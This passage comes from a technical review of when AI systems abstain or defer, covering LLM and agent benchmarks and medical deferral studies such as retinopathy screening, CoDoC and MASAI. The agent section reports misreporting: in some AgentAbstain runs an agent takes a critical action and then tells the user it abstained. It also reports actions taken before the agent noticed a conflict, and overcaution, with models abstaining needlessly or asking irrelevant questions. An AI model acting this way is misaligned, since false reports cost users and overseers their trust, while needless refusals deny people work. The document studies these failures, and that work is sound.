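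The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, a set of medical questions with missing context. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

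Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science questions. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, while its abstention stayed flat or fell. Doubts that appeared in the reasoning were often missing from the final answer. The researchers suspect the cause is the training reward, which favours definite answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention considerably without causing many needless abstentions.

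*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to express it. This finding is encouraging for probes, which can read such information directly.

The models in AbstentionBench are now old, but its finding about reasoning has partly held up. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures paired with robot instructions that they should have declined. The best model abstained on 39.0% of them, and more reasoning effort lowered abstention across the GPT 5.4 family. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different training reward improves abstention, which fits the suspicion that the reward lowers abstention, rather than reasoning itself.

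Newer models can also abstain too much. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the right answer among the options. When the right answer was among them, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

ChatGPT Astra had the highest abstention rate and the largest rise, from 63.0% to about 74%. If half the questions had no right option, nearly half its abstentions would still fall on questions that had one. Some of those abstentions may be sensible, since a model that doesn't know the answer should decline even when the answer is listed. But the abstention rate mostly reflects how cautious a model is in general, so a builder can't use it to measure how well the model recognises a bad question.

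### When agents stop and ask

An agent can do damage before it declines a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a reason not to act, such as conflicting records or a broken tool. An agent scores only if it declines that task and completes the other, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random whether to act can't score above 25% on average.

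The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were about as likely to refuse when a task would change something, for example by sending money, as when it only required a report. Chow's rule would make them more cautious in the first case, because an error would do more harm.

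In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it took a critical action and then told the user it had abstained. A check on the final message would count these runs as successes. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The test for deferral therefore has to come before each irreversible action. In tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had already returned evidence of it.

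Agents also miss chances to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person, which supplied missing information only if the question was about one of the gaps. The table shows the database results, where a model passes a task if any of three attempts succeeds.

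| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The benchmark counts any question outside its list of gaps as irrelevant. By this measure, 45% to 64% of the questions were needless, and on the programming tasks the figure reached 74% for Claude, though a few of these questions may have been reasonable. No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks. Pass rates are low partly because an agent has to find every gap. If it independently found each of four gaps 80% of the time, it would find all four only 41% of the time.

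Asking everything at the start wouldn't work either. In the database task that Trinh and colleagues gave Claude, most gaps became visible only once work had begun. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database and 11% when it didn't.

Training can improve this. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The fine-tuned model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped on programming tasks. Prompts may help too. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites work by Bonagiri and colleagues in which telling agents to quit when uncertain made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful.

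How often an agent should ask depends on what else it could do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource that competes with searching. In its case study on choosing suppliers, agents made no searches under a policy of always asking, and 160 under a policy of searching once before asking. The better policy depends on the burden of a search and of an interruption, so a builder needs to estimate both.

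### Carrying uncertainty between steps

Agents often express doubt in their text without changing what they do. In 45% of Claude's failures of one kind in HiL-Bench, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents kept querying a source after calling its results useless, and rarely stopped to answer even after five such judgements. These results favour putting the decision to stop in ordinary software outside the model.

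That software needs a number to act on, and prose is a poor way to carry uncertainty from step to step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, cites a finding that uncertainty passes unevenly from a source to its summary. If a report calls a diagnosis "possible" and the agent's summary drops the word, every later step treats the diagnosis as a fact.

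*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead updates a single probability, the chance that the agent will eventually succeed. Suppose it starts at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The agent then shows a warning sign, such as high token entropy, that is three times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The odds drop to 3 to 1, and the chance of failure rises from 0.10 to 0.25. If asking, which in the paper means handing over to a stronger model, carries a penalty of 20 and failure a penalty of 100, the agent should ask when the chance of failure exceeds 0.20, as it now does. Simulations matched the theory, including its prediction that the method fails when the probabilities are badly calibrated, but the paper leaves a full test on a real system to later work.

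Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for a general design that leaves language models as they are and puts Bayesian decision-making in the layer that coordinates them. They consider a full posterior over a model's weights infeasible for realistic systems, and doubt that it would represent the right uncertainty anyway. The coordinating layer instead keeps probabilities for a few quantities that matter to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It updates them after every message from a model or tool, and seeks more information only when the expected benefit justifies the resources needed to get it.

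Take the agent with a 0.25 chance of failure, and assume that the person it asks is always right. Acting has an expected cost of 25, and asking costs 20. A test costing 2 would raise an alarm in 80% of the cases that are going to fail and 10% of the others. The test stays silent 72.5% of the time, after which the chance of failure is 0.07 and the agent should act. Otherwise it should ask. The expected cost of this plan is

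$$2 + 0.275 \times 20 + 0.725 \times 6.9 \approx 12.5$$

so the agent should run the test before bothering anyone.

If the same fault triggers the warning sign twice, a naive update in this design counts it twice and raises the estimated chance of failure from 0.25 to 0.50. One remedy Papamarkou and colleagues suggest is to weaken each update. For example, taking the square root of the factor of three makes two copies of one warning count as one, but it also undercounts two independent warnings.

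The paper acknowledges that simple prompts and fixed workflows do well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is limited evidence that doing better requires an explicit Bayesian layer. Other approaches, such as reinforcement learning, can handle uncertainty without tracking probabilities. The paper offers examples and design patterns rather than experiments, so its case for the design depends on reasoning.

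That argument is strongest for deferral, where some mistakes are worse than others and someone has to be able to inspect the rule. It also lets the builder set a prior over something readable, which was the original attraction of function-space methods. The factor of three is hard to find, but a builder can estimate it from logged runs with known outcomes. If the warning sign appeared in 12 of 20 failed runs and 36 of 180 successful ones, the rates are 60% and 20%, which gives a factor of three. A new tool or kind of task can change those rates, and the builder then has to measure them again.

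## Handing the case to a person

A deferred case still needs a correct answer, and the reviewer may get it wrong. Chow's rule can include that chance of error, but most experiments on deferral leave it out. Diabetic retinopathy screening shows how much reviewer error matters, and it is also the main medical task on which researchers have compared a function-space method with other methods.

### The retinopathy benchmark

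Band and colleagues used photographs of retinas that an expert had graded from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The model had to predict whether the grade was 2 or higher, the point at which international guidelines call for an ophthalmologist. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 American images from the EyePACS dataset, then tested them on 42,670 more American images and on 2,929 images from APTOS, an Indian dataset with different patients and cameras and more blur and artefacts. They didn't use any Indian images for tuning in the main comparison.

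For each method, they set aside the images with the highest predictive entropy, as if referring them to an expert, and measured accuracy on the rest. The table gives this accuracy in per cent. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, none referred | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
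| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Radial variational inference | 74.2 | 81.8 | 83.8 | 71.8 | 81.5 | 85.9 |
| Rank-1 network | 87.7 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| FSVI | 89.8 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Mean-field ensemble | 87.8 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
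| Radial ensemble | 74.2 | 83.4 | 85.9 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 86.7 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 89.3 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| FSVI ensemble | 90.6 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 89.8 |

The radial and rank-1 methods both work in weight space. The radial method changes how weights are sampled during training, and the rank-1 method limits the randomness to a few numbers per layer.

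In the FSVI paper, Rudner and colleagues write that only Monte Carlo dropout did better than FSVI on this task, which is true of accuracy for single networks on the American images. On the Indian images, FSVI was the most accurate single network before referral and also beat dropout after referral. But mean-field variational inference, a plain weight-space method, beat both once half the images had gone to an expert. The version of FSVI in this benchmark had random weights only in its last layer, so it couldn't represent uncertainty about the features.

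Referral helped much less in India. For the ordinary network, referring the most uncertain half of the images raised accuracy by 7.3 points on American images but only 1.4 points on Indian ones. Referring 70% of the Indian images left the network slightly less accurate than referring none.

AUROC for diagnosing the disease fell for most methods as they referred more Indian images. At 70% referral, it was 0.55 for the ordinary network, 0.65 for dropout, 0.77 for FSVI and 0.93 for mean-field variational inference. In an extreme case, a model can have 85% accuracy and an AUROC near 0.5. Suppose it keeps 100 eyes instead of referring them and confidently calls them all healthy, but 15 are diseased and have scores similar to those of the healthy eyes. All 15 mistakes are missed disease, and no specialist will see those patients.

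A clinic that checked only how well the methods diagnosed before any cases were referred would have had no warning. The British National Health Service asks for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity (the share of healthy eyes correctly identified as healthy) of 80%. Essentially every method exceeded this standard on the Indian images, but only the dropout methods met it on the American ones.

The uncertainty score didn't detect the change of country either. When Band and colleagues used predictive entropy to tell Indian images from American ones, AUROC was 0.38 for the ordinary network, 0.42 for FSVI and 0.51 for mean-field variational inference. Values below 0.5 mean that the Indian images tended to get lower uncertainty. A threshold chosen on American images could therefore refer a smaller share of Indian patients, even though the clinic might want to refer more.

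The benchmark's other test used 3,524 eyes with disease of grade 3 or 4, more severe than any in training. All of these eyes were diseased, so accuracy here is the share that the model recognised as diseased.

| Method | None referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Radial variational inference | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
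| Rank-1 network | 67.5% | 82.6% | 92.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| FSVI | 68.6% | 88.5% | 99.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |

FSVI recognised fewer severe cases than the ordinary network and overtook it only at 70% referral. The referral columns also overstate how well every method would do in a clinic, which can't set a referral rate for severe cases alone. A clinic has to apply one threshold to all patients, and FSVI's entropy separated severe cases from milder ones no better than chance (0.49). The best shift detector, an ensemble of radial networks, scored 0.80 on this separation but recognised only 54% of the severe cases.

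Tuning with a few images from the new site can help. Band and colleagues repeated the tuning with some Indian images in the validation data, without training on them. Dropout's accuracy on Indian images, averaged over all referral rates, rose from 88.9% to 90.8%. The deep ensemble's accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.0% to 90.7%.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

These figures leave out what happens to the referred patients. They describe the safety of the whole system only if the reviewer gets every referred case right. If the model keeps a share $c$ of the cases, the system's accuracy is

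$$A = c\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1-c)\,h$$

where $a_{\text{kept}}$ is the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps and $h$ is the reviewer's accuracy on the referred ones. Referral improves on the model alone only if $h$ is higher than the model's own accuracy on the referred cases. With half the cases referred, the benchmark's figures are enough to work that out. FSVI was right on 87.6% of all Indian images and 90.7% of the half it kept, so it was right on 84.5% of the half it referred.

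| Method | Model alone | Model on the referred half | System, reviewer 90% right | System, reviewer 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.2% | 84.8% | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.1% | 76.1% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8% | 85.5% | 89.1% | 84.1% |
| FSVI | 87.6% | 84.5% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5% | 82.6% | 91.2% | 86.2% |

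A reviewer who is right 80% of the time makes the FSVI system worse than FSVI alone. The same reviewer improves the mean-field system, because that method is better at referring its own mistakes. The 80% and 90% accuracies are invented, since the benchmark has no second reading of the images. Its reference labels come from a medical expert's grade, and Band and colleagues note that some are wrong.

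A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor estimate of $h$. The referred images are the ones that were hard for the model, and if blur or bad lighting made them hard, they will probably be hard for a person too. The builder needs to measure reviewers' accuracy on referred cases.

By the same arithmetic, FSVI was wrong on 15.5% of the Indian images it referred, so a reviewer would check six or seven images to find one mistake. Referring half of the American test set would mean 21,335 reviews, or nearly 1,800 hours at five minutes each.

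### Learning to defer

If reviewers have strengths and weaknesses, a system can try to learn them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier and a deferral rule together. Each training example contains an input $x$, the right label $y$ and the expert's own answer $m$. When all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer if

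$$\max_k P(y = k \mid x) \;\le\; P(m = y \mid x)$$

This is Chow's rule with a fallible reviewer and the price of a review set to zero.

To learn it, they add one extra output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. If $s_k$ is the network's probability for label $k$ and $s_\perp$ its probability for deferring, the loss on one example is

$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log s_\perp$$

The second term rewards deferral only on cases the expert got right. Suppose a scan has a 0.7 chance of being diseased, and the expert is right on 80% of scans like it. The loss is then lowest when the three outputs are 0.39 for disease, 0.17 for healthy and 0.44 for deferral. Deferral has the largest output, so the system defers. If the expert were right on only 60% of such scans, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would answer.

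Training the two parts together matters when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group. A straight line can separate healthy from diseased patients in the smaller group, but not in the larger one. A linear classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and probably does badly on both. If it is trained jointly, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

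An uncertainty score can still improve a system that learns when to defer. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* compares three systems that predict from medical records whether a patient has other illnesses. Ordinary learning to defer had to defer 54% of patients to reach the target F1 score of 0.82, up from 0.70 without deferral. A version that also used uncertainty reached the target by deferring 49%. Deferring on uncertainty alone helped only slightly.

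Learning to defer assumes that future cases and expert answers come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a new camera makes the model misdiagnose 40% of one kind of scan, but its estimated accuracy on those scans stays at 98%. If the expert's estimated accuracy is 95%, the system diagnoses the scans itself, even if the expert would get 90% of them right. The deferral output comes from the same network as the diagnosis, so it can be just as wrong on an unfamiliar input. A function-space prior might help by lowering the model's confidence on such inputs, but none of these experiments combine one with learning to defer.

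The expert can change as well. A clinic may hire a new specialist, or its staff may get better at reading images from the new camera. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who change over time.

### CoDoC

Many clinics buy a diagnostic model that they aren't allowed to retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which is designed for this situation. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, not the image.

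CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinician are right at each value of the model's score. A constant sets the trade-off between missed disease and false alarms. CoDoC defers at the scores where the clinician does better, usually in the middle of the range.

The estimates are smoothed because confirmed cases of disease are scarce. Suppose only the case with a score of 0.42 needs a clinician, and the nearest other scores are 0.30 and 0.60. A rule that defers between 0.31 and 0.43 and one that defers between 0.41 and 0.59 then look equally good on past data, but they will treat future patients differently. Smoothing produces a definite boundary between deferring and answering.

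The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

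The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives and a 66% lower workload than double reading. The specificities in the table imply a smaller reduction in false positives, about 21%, from 390 to 310 per 10,000 women without cancer. The other setting raises false positives to 490. The researchers still describe its specificity as "non-inferior" because their test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, a very generous margin for a screening programme.

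CoDoC can't help if the score doesn't indicate where the clinician is better. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have significantly improved results. A clinic can check this on its own records before buying anything.

The researchers say that CoDoC is robust to several kinds of shift. But in one of the American tests, they trained its deferral rule on 7,074 examinations from the same dataset as the test cases. That test shows that the method can work at a new hospital after retraining, not that a rule learned at one hospital works at another. Its test set also contained only about 30 cancers. If a new scanner lowers the scores of diseased patients, CoDoC will treat them like healthy patients with the same scores, because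 it uses only the score to decide.

CoDoC also relies on clinicians' past decisions, made when no machine had told them that a case was difficult. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) state in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that they tested the system only on historic data, and that manufacturers and clinics will have to learn how clinicians interact with it.

### What the message does to the reviewer

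Two experiments tested whether people decide differently when they know that a model has deferred. In both, they did.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. People were significantly more accurate when they were told only that the model had deferred.

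The researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right only half the time, so its predictions were as useful as a coin toss and hiding them could hardly do harm. But a model's best guess on a deferred case is often poor too, so the result is still a good reason to hide that guess at least until the reviewer has recorded an answer.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome effect. They gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three. Everyone first judged three patients without AI, then six more with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw a message that the model deferred to the clinician instead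 of its doubtful predictions.

On the conditions where the model did badly, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who knew the model had deferred failed to treat significantly more patients who needed treatment than clinicians working without AI did. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

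Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making participants confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The design also favoured deferral, because it used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real uncertainty score would let some wrong predictions through, and these would also harm clinicians, as they did in the other group.

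The accuracy $h$ in the earlier formula therefore depends on how the system hands over the case. A clinic that measures its specialists' accuracy on ordinary work and uses that as $h$ may overestimate the benefit of deferring, especially for missed disease.

Reviewers may also get used to finding nothing, because when OOD inputs are rare, most of an OOD detector's flags are ordinary cases, as the calculation for setting a threshold showed. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding some cases with known answers to the queue keeps targets from becoming too rare and measures how many the reviewers miss.

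Delay can grow much faster than workload. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from referral to answer is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of cases the reviewers can handle per hour and $\lambda$ the number that arrive. With a capacity of 10 per hour, a case takes half an hour on average if 8 arrive per hour, and two hours if 9.5 arrive. Above 10, the queue grows without limit. A new camera that raises referrals by a fifth can thus make the wait four times as long, which matters little for a yearly eye examination and a great deal for a patient who can't breathe.

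### Scores that route real patients

The best prospective evidence comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, a commercial system gave each mammogram a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the others. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that the AI group required 44% fewer readings. In follow-up results published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group.

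These are strong results for using a score to decide how much human attention a case gets. They are weaker evidence for deferral on uncertainty:

- The score measured the risk of cancer, and a model can be very sure that a risk is high or wrongly sure that it is low.
- A person read every mammogram, so the model never answered alone.
- The radiologists also saw marks that the system had placed on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of assistance.

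Other systems are closer to deferral but lack this kind of test. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that stages liver fibrosis and decides when to rely on the model and when to ask a radiologist. On its test sets, the system reduced the need for a radiologist by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early fibrosis, so there was something to gain from combining them.

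None of these systems uses a function-space score, and there seems to be no published trial that used one to decide which patients a clinician would see. The closest test so far is the retinopathy benchmark, which used stored images and no reviewers.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need certification by an outside body. It requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act, monitor the system in use and keep its logs. Manufacturers must collect data on performance after the sale. These duties do not yet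 apply to medical devices.

A deferral queue doesn't satisfy these requirements by itself. Staff see only the cases the system sends them, and its most dangerous mistakes are among the cases it decides itself. Staff can't oversee those cases unless someone also checks a sample of them.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a device together with a plan that describes each future change and how the manufacturer will test it. The plan could perhaps cover a new threshold for each new type of camera, which might otherwise need a separate submission. Neither set of rules prescribes an uncertainty method or a maximum miss rate, so the manufacturer still has to justify its choice of both.

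### A checklist for judging a deferral system

1. **What triggers a deferral?** The builder should be able to say whether the score estimates the chance of error, unfamiliarity or the risk of disease, and why that is the right target.
2. **Does the score beat a simple one?** Compare it with the entropy of an ordinary network and with a small ensemble, at the same referral rate.
3. **Does referral still work after a realistic shift?** Use images from another site or camera. Accuracy on the kept cases should clearly rise as the system refers more.
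4. **Which mistakes remain?** Count missed disease and false alarms separately among the kept cases.
5. **How does the threshold behave on mixed cases?** Apply one fixed threshold to familiar and unfamiliar cases together, and report how many of each it refers.
6. **How good are the reviewers on referred cases?** Measure them on those cases, with the same screen and message they will see in use, and compare them with the model on the same cases.
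7. **What does the reviewer see?** Hide the model's guess until the reviewer has recorded an answer, and check whether the message that the model deferred leads to more missed disease.
8. **Can the reviewers keep up?** Calculate the waiting time for normal referrals and for the worst plausible surge, and decide in advance who may suspend automatic answers.
9. **Who checks the cases that nobody reviews?** Audit a random sample of accepted answers, and put known cases into the review queue.
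10. **What happens when something changes?** A new camera, a model update or a new group of reviewers should each lead to a fresh test of the threshold.
11. **Has anyone tested the whole system on live cases?** Results from stored images and old decisions justify a trial, but they can't replace one.
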